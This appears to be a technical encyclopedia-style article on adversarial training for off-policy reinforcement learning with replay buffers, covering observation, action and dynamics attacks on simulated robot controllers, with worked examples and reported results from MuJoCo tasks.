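# Adversarial training for off-policy reinforcement learning with replay buffers

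## Off-policy learning, replay buffers and attacks on observations

Adversarial training methods for off-policy reinforcement learning teach a controller to keep working when its sensor readings are wrong in the most damaging way. The controller is usually a neural network that moves a robot or a simulated body. Off-policy reinforcement learning trains it on stored past experience, much of it gathered by earlier, less skilled versions of the same controller. Adversarial training feeds a network inputs distorted to make it fail, and trains it until it performs well despite them. Researchers test the combination mostly in the physics simulator MuJoCo, on tasks such as controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant".

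### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in a state s, which for a walking robot might be the angles and velocities of its joints. The agent chooses an action a, here a list of real numbers such as motor torques. The environment answers with a reward r, a number that measures how well the step went, and moves to a next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

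R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return. Many methods use two networks to do this. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

On-policy methods learn only from experience collected by the current policy. The standard example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several training passes over that batch, then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. A typical PPO loop, printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes ten passes by default and stops early if the policy has changed too much.

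Even this brief reuse of data needs a safeguard. PPO multiplies each action's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. It then removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored PPO at 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The score without clipping was negative because of very poor performance on one task, half-cheetah.

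Off-policy methods store old data and reuse it. The three most important in continuous control are deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor twin delayed DDPG (TD3), and soft actor-critic (SAC). *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) says that off-policy methods need far fewer interactions with the environment but require more computation and often careful tuning, while on-policy methods are more stable and have stronger theoretical support. It also treats the distinction as a spectrum, since PPO's later passes already use data from a slightly outdated policy.

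The saving in data can determine whether a task is feasible. A robot, for example, breaks if it falls too often during training. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk in about 160,000 steps, or roughly two hours of real time, without using a simulator.

### Why an old transition is still good

An off-policy learner stores each step as a transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) describes the buffer used in DDPG. It has a finite size and drops its oldest transitions when full, and the learner draws a small random batch from it at every step. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions, which would otherwise disrupt neural network training.

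The licence to reuse comes from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

Two of the terms on the right, r and s′, depend only on the environment. For example, physics determines how a robot's body responds to a given torque in a given posture, whichever policy chose the torque. The third term, a′, depends on the policy, but it isn't stored in the buffer. The learner gets it from the current policy each time it uses the transition. Lillicrap and colleagues conclude that a learner can estimate Q for one policy from transitions generated by another, called the behaviour policy.

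The mix of states and actions in a replay buffer becomes outdated as the policy changes. The buffer holds those that past policies favoured, but the current policy may spend its time in states the buffer barely covers, where the critic has little data to base its estimates on.

### One update of soft actor-critic

SAC is a good worked example because most recent work on off-policy robustness builds on it. Its actor is random by design. SAC trains the policy to maximize both reward and entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and a temperature α sets the weight on entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues describe one update as follows.

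The learner samples a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer. For each one, the current actor proposes a fresh action a′ at s′, and the learner forms the critic target:

y = r + γ [ min( Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slowly updated copies of two separately trained critics. Taking the smaller of their two estimates counters overestimation. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that, in methods of this type, critic errors tend to inflate the value estimates and the inflation accumulates from update to update. The last term is the entropy bonus.

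Next the learner moves each critic towards the target by a gradient step on the squared error, averaged over the batch:

L(Qᵢ) = mean of ½ ( Qᵢ(s, a) − y )²

Then it updates the actor. At each sampled state s the actor proposes a new action â, and the learner takes a gradient step to reduce

L(π) = mean of [ α log π(â|s) − min( Q₁(s, â), Q₂(s, â) ) ]

The gradient passes from the critic through the action to the actor's weights, so it shifts the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. This step uses only the stored state s, not the stored action, reward or next state, which matters when the stored data contain attacks.

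Finally, the learner adjusts α to move the policy's entropy towards a target level, and moves each target copy slightly towards its critic with the update Q̄ᵢ ← τQᵢ + (1 − τ)Q̄ᵢ, where τ is close to zero.

For example, suppose a stored transition has reward 2, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2. At s′ the current actor proposes an action that the two copies value at 100 and 104, with log π(a′|s′) = −1.5. The target is 2 + 0.99 × (100 + 0.3), or about 101.3. A hundred thousand updates later, the learner draws the same transition again. The actor now proposes a better action at s′, which the two copies value at 110 and 108, with the same log-probability. The target rises to about 109.2, although the stored transition has not changed.

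DDPG and TD3 work the same way but without the entropy term. DDPG has one critic and an actor that returns a single action for each state. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TD3 as training two critics towards the smaller of their predictions and adding random noise to the action in the critic target, so that similar actions receive similar values.

### An adversary between the sensors and the policy

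All of this assumes that the policy sees the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), drop the assumption. Their model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), adds one component to the standard set-up, an adversary ν:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a perturbed observation s̃ near s.
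3. The policy sees only s̃ and draws its action a from π(·|s̃).
4. The environment pays the reward for s and a, and moves to a next state that also depends on s and a.

The adversary changes the agent's observations without directly changing the environment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. The car's true position is unchanged, but its reading is wrong, so it makes a turn that would be correct at the reported position and hits a wall.

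Without a limit the adversary could show the policy anything, so the model gives it an attack budget ε. Usually no coordinate of the observation may move by more than ε:

|s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary perturbation budgets of 0.05 for the walker, 0.075 for the hopper, and 0.15 for the half-cheetah and the ant. The ant's observation has 111 coordinates, and the adversary may shift all of them at every step.

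Robust training then has a max-min objective:

max over π, min over ν within ε, of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

with each action aₜ drawn from π(·|s̃ₜ). The inner minimum looks for the adversary that costs a given policy the most over the whole episode. The outer maximum looks for the policy that does best against its own worst adversary.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the agent's policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which its actions are the perturbations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. If the adversary stays fixed, the agent faces a harder, partially observable problem, in which a single observation no longer identifies the state and a memory of earlier observations can help. Alternating training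 follows this split by training one side at a time while the other stays fixed.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always as good as any random one. This can fail when an adversary alters the observations, and the 2020 paper gives a counterexample with three states and two actions. Without an attack, the best policy earns a reward at every step. If an adversary presents the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, that policy chooses wrongly every time and earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its observation, so the adversary cannot hurt it, and it still collects some reward. The same example shows that there may be no single policy that is best in every state. The max-min objective remains usable because it ranks policies by expected return from the starting states alone.

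### One-step and projected gradient attacks

The idea of training against a worst case came to deep learning through image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over network weights θ, images x with labels y, and small perturbations δ:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

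L is the network's loss, which measures its error. The inner problem is to attack the network, and the outer problem is to train it on the attacked images with their labels unchanged. The attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

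x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes several smaller steps of size η and, after each, pulls the result back inside the budget. Π stands for that pull:

x ← Π[ x + η · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ) ]

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes about as near to the worst case as any gradient-based attack can.

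A controller has no labels, so an attacker needs a substitute for the loss. The critic is the obvious one. A PGD attack on SAC looks for the observation that makes the actor choose the action the critic rates lowest:

s̃ ← Π[ s̃ − η · sign( ∇ Q(s, π(s̃)) ) ]

The gradient is with respect to s̃. The critic receives the true state s, and only the actor receives the perturbed state s̃, consistent with the SA-MDP. Another attack, maximal action difference (MAD), doesn't need a critic. It moves the policy's action as far as it can from the action the policy would take if it observed the true state.

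Attacks of this sort choose each perturbation from one state at a time, whereas the max-min objective covers whole episodes, so they can be far weaker than the worst case. In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on the half-cheetah task. Its natural return, the total reward of an episode without an attack, averaged 7,117. A gradient attack through a critic reduced that to 5,761. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning over full episodes reduced it to −660, with the cheetah running backwards. Surviving a gradient attack is therefore fairly weak evidence of robustness, at least if the attack uses an ordinary critic.

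*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) divides defences into two families. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, commonly for changes in the action when the observation shifts slightly. Attack-driven methods instead train the agent on episodes played under attack. This second family is the counterpart of adversarial training for classifiers, but a classifier trains on a fixed set of images, whereas a replay buffer holds data collected by earlier policies. Attacks aimed at those policies may not work against the current one.

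### Attacks on actions, on dynamics and on the training data

An adversary can interfere with an agent's observations, its actions or the environment's dynamics. An attack on observations changes the policy's input but not the environment itself. An attack on actions leaves the observations accurate but alters the action before the environment carries it out. An attack on dynamics changes how the environment responds, either by choosing the worst case from a set of possible transition rules or by applying forces. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained an agent against an adversary that applied forces, to prepare the agent for changes in mass and friction.

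The point the adversary attacks affects both what the agent has to learn and what the replay buffer stores. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a fixed opponent that pushes on the body, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because it sees the true state and the pushes are part of the physics. An attack on an observation leaves the physical record of state, executed action, reward and next state intact, but an attack on the dynamics alters the next state. The transition was reusable because it recorded how the environment responds to an action, and the attack changes that response.

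In a poisoning attack, an outsider tampers with the agent's training data, for instance by falsifying rewards, so that it learns a bad policy. Nakanishi and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which happen during training, from those in an SA-MDP, which target a trained policy in use. Adversarial training can resemble poisoning because it also adds perturbed data to the training set, but the developer does this deliberately and knows, or can record, the true state.

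### Two bridges in the fog

A smooth policy, one whose action probabilities barely change when the observation shifts, has some protection against attacks on observations. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the return a policy loses to its worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to its action probabilities. The constant is large, though. At γ = 0.99 it is nearly 20,000 times the largest single-step reward, so the bound is informative only if no allowed perturbation shifts those probabilities by more than about one per cent. The bound also compares a policy's return under attack only with its own return without attack, so it doesn't show whether another policy would have done better under attack.

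Nakanishi and colleagues give an example in which another policy would be safer. An agent has to cross a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but it may not be in fog. Suppose the narrow bridge extends 20 centimetres to either side of its centre line, and fog can shift the agent's estimate of its own position by 30 centimetres. An agent that steers gently and steadily towards what it takes for the centre can still step off the edge. On a bridge that extends two metres to either side, the same error is harmless. The agent has to choose before it steps onto either bridge, so it must know in advance how fog will affect the crossing. A penalty on jumpy actions, computed one state at a time, does not provide that information.

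The 2021 paper isolates the effect in a small grid world with a target and some traps. The agent stores its values in a table instead of a neural network, so non-smooth function approximation can't cause its errors. An adversary that shifts the observed position by a single cell still repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. A solver for partially observable problems finds a policy with a little memory that recovers almost the full reward against the same adversary.

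Both weaknesses appear to be present in larger tasks, in different proportions. On the ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty averaged a return of 2,511 under the strongest attack Zhang and colleagues found, while a recurrent policy trained against a learned adversary averaged only 716. Combining the two defences raised the average to 3,765. On the hopper, the smoothness penalty alone never matched training against the learned adversary, however heavily they weighted it, and at the heaviest setting the natural return fell from 3,705 to 1,436.

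## Why attacks on the current policy do not match stored data

A replay buffer keeps data for a long time. Nakanishi and colleagues give SAC a buffer of one million transitions and update the networks after every environment step. Their half-cheetah agents train for one million steps, so no transition leaves the buffer. At the end of training, a uniformly sampled transition is on average half a million updates old.

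Attacks on the current policy can fail to match stored data in three ways. A stored perturbation may no longer harm the policy (a stale attack). The stored states may differ from those the policy visits under attack (a state coverage problem). If the adversary also learns, its stored experience comes from interactions with an older version of the agent (a moving opponent problem). These mismatches have different causes and need different remedies, but each leaves part of the transition usable.

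### What an observation attack leaves intact

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, an earlier version of the 2025 work, stress that the perturbation deceives only the policy. In symbols:

P(r, s′ | s, s̃, a) = P(r, s′ | s, a)

The outcome depends on the true state s and the executed action a, not on the perturbed observation. If a false reading makes a walker swing its leg too far and fall, the transition still correctly records what that swing does from that posture. The critic takes true states and executed actions as inputs, so (s, a, r, s′) is a correct sample for it whether the attack was strong, weak, random or absent.

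The value of an action when the attacks continue afterwards satisfies its own Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with s̃′ drawn from ν(·|s′) and a′ drawn from π(·|s̃′)

As in ordinary SAC, the learner takes r and s′ from the buffer and generates a new a′. It must also regenerate the next perturbation s̃′, which depends on the current adversary. The 2025 algorithm does this and stores no perturbed observations.

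*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the strength of an attack. The adversary adapts the size of each perturbation to the agent's situation, and the buffer records the sizes it used. But the size is recomputed for the next-state part of the target, because the networks that select it have changed since the data was stored.

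All this requires the true state. Suppose the learner stored only what the agent saw. The outcome of an action would then depend on which true states lay behind the observation:

P(r, s′ | s̃, a) = Σₛ P(s | s̃) P(r, s′ | s, a), where P(s | s̃) is proportional to ρ(s) ν(s̃|s)

Here ρ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, which changes with the policy. For example, an adversary might show the reading 1.0 whether the true state is 0.9 or 1.1. If an early policy spends most of its time at 0.9, the buffer fills mostly with outcomes from 0.9. A later policy that mostly visits 1.1 then learns the wrong consequences for a reading of 1.0, even if the adversary never changes.

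The alternating method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 records perturbed observations. This is safe in their method because every batch comes from the current agent and the current adversary. They also report that training the policy and its advantage function (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average) on true states gave worse results. This is weak evidence against giving the true state to the critic alone, because the comparison changed the inputs of both parts together. The policy has to train on perturbed observations, since it will receive those in use.

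The learner can reuse less stored data after an attack on actions or dynamics than after an attack on observations. After an attack on actions, a stored transition is correct only if it records the action the environment executed, rather than the one the agent intended. After an attack on dynamics, the learner can't replace the altered s′ without a simulator or a model of the environment, whereas it can recompute a perturbed observation from s, the actor and the critic.

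### Stale attacks

The worst observation for a policy π at state s is the one that leads to the action with the lowest value:

s̃*(π) = argmin of Q(s, π(s̃)) over all s̃ with |s̃ − s| ≤ ε

The worst-case perturbation solves a minimization problem that depends on the policy, so a perturbation that was worst for an old policy may not be worst for a new one. It cannot do more damage to the new policy than that policy's own worst-case observation.

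A one-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. The true state is s = 1 and the attack budget is ε = 0.2, so the adversary can show the policy any state s̃ from 0.8 to 1.2. The critic is Q(s, a) = −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1. The old policy is a = 2s̃ − 0.9 and the new one is a = 2s̃ − 1.1.

| Observation shown | Old policy: action | Old policy: value | New policy: action | New policy: value |
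|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 (no attack) | 1.1 | −0.01 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.3 | −0.09 |

The buffer would hold 1.2, the worst observation for the old policy. Under the new policy, this observation lowers the value from −0.01 to −0.09, a loss of 0.08. That is a third of the 0.24 loss caused by the new policy's worst observation, 0.8. A random observation within the budget would reduce the value by about 0.05 on average, so the stored attack is now not much more effective than noise.

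Training could easily produce this pair of policies. Both have the form a = 2s̃ − c, with c = 0.9 for the old policy and c = 1.1 for the new one. At the observation 1.2 the old policy's action is too high, so a gradient step raises c, and a large enough step takes it to 1.1. If the learner then draws the same stored observation again, the action there is 1.3, which is still too high, so the next step raises c further. At c = 1.2 the value at the stored observation has improved to −0.04, but the agent's worst-case value, at 0.8, has fallen to −0.36. Training on a fresh attack would instead have lowered c towards 1, where both ends of the range give −0.16.

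With a smaller budget, the stale attack can help the new policy. At ε = 0.05, the worst observation for the old policy is 1.05, and the new policy responds to it with the correct action, 1.0.

For small budgets there is a general rule. Let gᵢ be the gradient of Q(s, π(s̃)) with respect to coordinate i of the observation, for the current policy and at the true state. The strongest one-step attack shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its gradient and lowers the value by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. A stored one-step attack used the signs of an older gradient. If coordinates whose sign has not changed account for a share p of the sum Σ|gᵢ|, then

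damage of the stored attack ≈ (2p − 1) · ε Σ|gᵢ|

At p = 0.75, half the damage remains, and at p = 0.5, none does. In the Ant environment, 111 signs can flip separately, so a stored attack would probably do less damage gradually rather than fail all at once.

Stale perturbations also harm the critic target. Suppose a stored transition leads to the state in the example, and the learner evaluates the new policy there at the old observation. The learner then uses −0.09 in the target instead of the worst-case value of −0.25, so it overestimates the next state's value under attack by 0.16. If the same gap recurred at every later state, the errors would add up to about 16 with γ = 0.99.

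### State coverage

Recomputing the attack on each sampled state removes staleness but leaves the states themselves as they were. The buffer contains a mixture from all the policies and attacks that filled it, while robustness depends on the states that the current pair would reach:

buffer: ρ_B(s) = (1/N) Σₖ d(s; πₖ, νₖ)

needed: d(s; π, ν)

Here d(s; π, ν) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s under attack ν, and πₖ and νₖ are the policy and attack that collected transition k. The difference can be large because small errors in action compound over an episode, and because an adversary steers the agent toward states with low rewards. Suppose a walker leans dangerously far forward in one of every 1,000 steps without an attack, and in one of every five under attack. A buffer of unattacked episodes would then yield about one such transition in every four batches of 256. A buffer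 that matched the attacked episodes would yield about 50 in each batch.

Nakanishi and colleagues came close to isolating this effect by training agents with fresh attacks in every update and varying only how much the adversary influenced data collection. The worst score across attacks is the finished agent's lowest average return under any of the attacks they tried.

| Adversary's share in data collection | Half-cheetah: natural return | Half-cheetah: worst score | Ant: natural return | Ant: worst score |
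|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,083 | 1,290 | 6,062 | 40 |
| Half | 7,782 | 2,660 | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| All | 6,100 | 3,329 | 6,069 | 2,908 |

The ant agents also had a smoothness penalty, but the half-cheetah agents in this comparison did not. Each figure comes from the median of eight training runs, tested over 20 episodes. On the ant, the two higher worst-case scores have standard deviations of about 1,300, so the difference between half and full attack means little. The drop to 40 without any attacked data is much too large to be noise.

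One proposed explanation is that a buffer of favourable states lets the critic account for the adversary only one step ahead. The target at s′ includes the value of an attacked action a′, but if no stored transition shows where such actions lead, the critic has to extrapolate that value. For example, if the buffer contains no transitions in which the robot stumbles, the critic can't reliably estimate how much a first misstep reduces the return.

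More attack during collection isn't always better, however. With full attack from the start, three of the eight ant runs settled on poor policies, compared with the usual two. The difference is small, but the proposed cause is plausible. A strong adversary that acts before the agent can walk fills the buffer with failures and leaves few examples of good movement. When the adversary started weak and gradually grew stronger, all eight runs learned stably.

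Poor coverage can also spoil the attack. Schott and colleagues choose attack strengths with a separate critic, trained on the states of a reference policy that lags behind the agent. They warn that as the agent drifts away from those states, the critic becomes inaccurate and the attack strengths either fall to zero or rise to the maximum. The agent may then lose robustness it had gained, or even its ordinary skill at the task. They therefore keep training the critic on new transitions and use importance ratios to account for the lag.

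### A moving opponent

An adversary that learns by reinforcement learning needs experience of its own, and its environment includes the agent. For an agent with policy π, the adversary's expected reward for showing s̃ in state s is

c(s, s̃) = E[ −r(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(·|s̃)

and the probability of the next state is

p̂(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃) p(s′ | s, a)

The adversary's rewards and transition rules both depend on the agent's policy π, so every update of the agent changes them, even though the physics of the environment stays the same. Zhang and colleagues store the adversary's experience as (s, Δ, −r, s′), where Δ is the perturbation. Each record shows the effect of Δ on the agent as it was when the record was collected.

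An adversary that reuses these records can learn the wrong attack, as the earlier example shows. With a one-step reward of −(a − 1)², the adversary earned 0.25 by showing the old policy 1.2 and 0.09 by showing it 0.8, so it learned to prefer 1.2. The two rewards are reversed against the new policy, but further training on the old records strengthens the preference for 1.2.

Recomputing a perturbation doesn't correct these data, because the old record contains the reward for action 1.5, while the new policy would choose 1.3 at the same observation. The record doesn't show what 1.3 would have earned, so the adversary needs either a new trial in the environment or an estimate from the agent's critic. Methods that put the attack into the critic's target are based on the second option.

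The difficulty disappears if the agent stops changing. Nakanishi and colleagues tested finished agents by using SAC, with its replay buffer, to train adversaries on the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Against an ant agent trained with ordinary SAC, the SAC adversary lowered the average return to −1,953, while an adversary trained with on-policy PPO lowered it to −725. These were the strongest results from only four SAC runs and about seventy PPO runs. An adversary can therefore learn very well from replayed data, as long as all the data come from encounters with the same agent.

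The next table sets out what each learner can reuse after an observation attack.

| Stored data | Agent | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| True state s | Reusable, though the mix of states may be wrong | Reusable as a place to compute a new attack |
| Executed action a with r and s′ | Correct sample for a critic on true states | Correct physics, but the current agent may act differently |
| Perturbed observation s̃ | Still within the budget, but perhaps no longer harmful | A past choice, perhaps no longer a good one |
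| Reward −r and next state s′ as the result of s̃ | Not needed | Correct only for the agent that collected them |
| Next perturbation and next action | Must be recomputed | Must be recomputed |

### Why alternating training stayed on-policy

Alternating training keeps one side fixed while the other learns from a fresh batch, so neither side learns against an opponent that is changing. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the two sides switched after each round of updates, so neither trained on data from a much older opponent.

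Nakanishi and colleagues explained in 2024 why this procedure had not carried over to replay buffers. The adversary learns from the agent's trajectories, but the agent keeps changing, so the adversary can't use trajectories gathered earlier. The 2025 paper adds that the agent also depends on the adversary, and that this mutual dependence effectively doubles the number of samples required. It also says that, to its authors' knowledge, no off-policy actor-critic method could handle this interaction within the standard framework. This claim does not cover every robust off-policy method. Liang and colleagues had already made an off-policy method for discrete actions robust by estimating worst-case values, without training an adversary.

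The obstacle is mainly the adversary's data, as the hybrid SAC-PPO shows. Nakanishi and colleagues built it for comparison, with an agent that learns from a replay buffer and an adversary that learns on-policy. On the half-cheetah, the agent trained for one million steps and the adversary needed another five million. The adversary collected 2,048 steps at a time, and the agent took only about 410 steps between those batches. The agent kept SAC's data efficiency, but collecting fresh data for the adversary used up most of the steps this saved.

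Their own methods do not need separate experience for the adversary. They use a symmetry between the two sides' value functions to derive the attack from the agent's critic, so they do not have to store the rewards an adversary received against an older agent. State coverage is still a problem. They call the mismatch between the replay data and the distribution that the current behaviour policy produces a remaining "key challenge", and leave better control of attack intensity to future work. In one of their two methods, even new data have this mismatch, because the agent collects data under uniform random noise and faces PGD attacks only in its updates. Gradient attacks at every environment step would take too much computation.

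### How much stale data ordinary off-policy learning tolerates

SAC already learns well from very old transitions, so a few outdated perturbations may add little to a problem that replay buffers have always had. This is partly true, but how far depends on the mismatch between the stored perturbations and attacks on the current policy.

SAC usually works in practice despite a mismatch in state coverage: it averages its losses over the states in the buffer, although the current policy visits them in different proportions. In ordinary training this mismatch also shrinks, because the current policy collects the new data, and as it settles down the buffer fills with the states it visits. If the agent collects data without an attack, however, the buffer comes to match the state distribution without an attack, d(s; π, no attack), rather than the distribution under attack, d(s; π, ν). The age of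 the data alone probably doesn't explain the ant's worst score of 40, because that agent trained for three million steps with a buffer of one million, so everything in the buffer at the end came from the last third of training.

The objection about stale attacks holds only if the learner discards the stored perturbation. A robust learner can recompute perturbations with some extra gradient steps, just as SAC recomputes the next action. The Bellman equation doesn't guarantee that a perturbation from the buffer is still the worst one. A stored perturbation is still valid data, since a robust agent should handle every observation within the budget. But if it replaces a fresh attack, it can push the policy in the wrong direction, as in the example.

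The agent can reuse a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) because p(s′ | s, a) stays fixed. The adversary's transition rule p̂(s′ | s, s̃) depends on the agent's policy, so it changes as the agent learns. The argument that justifies replay for the agent therefore does not apply to the adversary.

Recent data are a partial exception. The adversary's next-state probabilities can't change by more than the agent's action probabilities did at the observation shown:

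TV( p̂_new(·|s, s̃), p̂_old(·|s, s̃) ) ≤ TV( π_new(·|s̃), π_old(·|s̃) )

TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a SAC agent's action distribution has shifted by a TV of 0.05 at that observation, the adversary's old transition is still nearly right, and a short buffer could be useful. The bound does not guarantee this for DDPG and TD3, because their actors return a single action for each observation and any change in that action raises the TV to 1, its maximum. Their old transitions remain accurate only if the reward and the body's movement change little when the action does.

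## Storing attacked experience in the replay buffer

The most direct way to combine adversarial training with a replay buffer is to attack the agent while it acts, store the result, and train on it with an ordinary off-policy algorithm, without correcting for these mismatches. In this collection-time attack, the adversary perturbs each observation before the actor receives it, for example by PGD on the current critic. The learner can record the resulting step in several ways, and the choice changes what the networks learn.

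### What to store after an attack on observations

The learner can store only what the agent saw, (s̃, a, r, s̃′). An unmodified DDPG or SAC does this if the adversary is part of the environment, and the actor then trains on the kind of input it will face in deployment. But both s̃ and s̃′ are attacks on the policy that was acting at the time, so they become stale as the policy changes, and the critic target uses the stale s̃′ directly. The critic also averages over all the true states that could have produced an observation, in proportions that shift with the policy.

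Storing only true states, (s, a, r, s′), avoids both problems, but an ordinary SAC update on these records doesn't account for the attack. The critic target uses an action chosen from the true s′, and the actor's loss uses the true s. The adversary has only changed which actions the agent took, so it acts as an unusual form of exploration noise. The agent can learn to recover from bad actions, but its value estimates assume that every later observation will be correct.

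A record of true states therefore needs an update-time attack to go with it, as in the algorithm of Nakanishi and colleagues.

A learner can also store both versions. For the ant, an extra copy of the 111 coordinates for each of a million transitions takes about 0.44 gigabytes in single precision, which is affordable. The critic can then use the true state while the actor uses the perturbed observation:

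L(π) = mean of [ α log π(â|s̃) − Q(s, â) ], with â drawn from π(·|s̃)

This loss trains the actor on perturbed inputs and evaluates its actions by their value in the true state. The stored s̃ still becomes outdated as training continues, but the learner can compute a new one from the stored s. If the critic target also uses the stored attacked next observation, s̃′, the learner has to complete each record one step late, because the adversary doesn't compute s̃′ until the agent acts again.

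### Intended and executed actions

An attack on actions leaves the observation alone and changes what the motors do. The learner must then decide whether to store the action the policy intended or the one the environment executed. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, scale each intended torque up or down:

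ã = a + δ ⊙ a

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A value of δ = −0.3 for one joint means that the joint's motor delivers 30 per cent less torque than the policy specifies.

If the buffer stores the executed action ã, the critic learns the effects of the actions the body actually performs, and the transition remains correct even if the adversary changes. But the ordinary actor update then optimizes the policy's action as if it would be executed without interference. Storing the intended action a instead makes the interference part of the environment. The critic then learns the average outcome of intending a under the attacks in the buffer, and the policy can learn to compensate for them.

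The difference is visible in a single-step task where the reward is −(x − 1)², x is the executed action, and the attack is δ = −0.3.

| Stored action | Action the policy learns to intend | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 1.00 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Intended, all episodes attacked | 1.43 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Intended, half the episodes attacked | 1.14 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

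In the last row, the critic can't distinguish attacked from unattacked episodes, so the learned policy is a compromise between the two. Records of intended actions also go out of date. If the adversary switches to δ = +0.3, every old record comes from an environment in which the motors were weak.

Ayabe and colleagues describe the stored action inconsistently. Their text pairs the intended action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, but their pseudocode replaces the intended action with the executed one before the update. The text probably describes what they did, because their agents became much better at walking with disturbed motors, and training on executed actions gives ordinary TD3 little incentive to compensate for an attack.

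### Early attempts with DQN and DDPG

Researchers first tried adversarial training on agents that play Atari video games, in work reviewed by Zhang and colleagues (2020). Kos and Song reported preliminary results on Pong, using weak one-step attacks. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir extended the approach to several games, using the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN is an off-policy method that estimates a value for each of a few discrete actions and picks the action with the highest value. They found that the agents had trouble adapting to attacks during training. On Pong, their adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, where the maximum is 21.

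In 2018 Pattanaik and co-authors used multi-step gradient attacks to train agents for continuous control, but they mostly tested the agents against changes in the environment rather than false observations. Their attack was also flawed because it searched for an observation s̃ that minimised Q(s̃, π(s̃)), which is a state that would be bad for the agent if the observation were true. It should have minimised Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent chooses after observing s̃. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

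They write that in most environments, naive adversarial training, such as putting adversarial states into the replay buffer, either makes training unstable and the agent worse or adds little robustness against strong attacks.

The experiment used DDPG on five tasks, with attacks on none, half or all of the training steps. Each configuration was run 11 times, and the agents were tested with five kinds of attack. The reported results are for the agent whose return under its strongest attack was the median. The last column shows DDPG with a smoothness penalty and no attacks during collection.

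| Task | No attacks in training: natural return | No attacks in training: under attack | Half the steps attacked: under attack | All steps attacked: natural return | All steps attacked: under attack | Smoothness penalty: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 31 | 1,082 | −52 | 2,007 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 41 | 973 | 24 | 1,609 |
| Walker | 1,870 | 790 | 837 | 462 | 302 | 1,210 |
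| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 39 | 1,000 | 82 | 423 |
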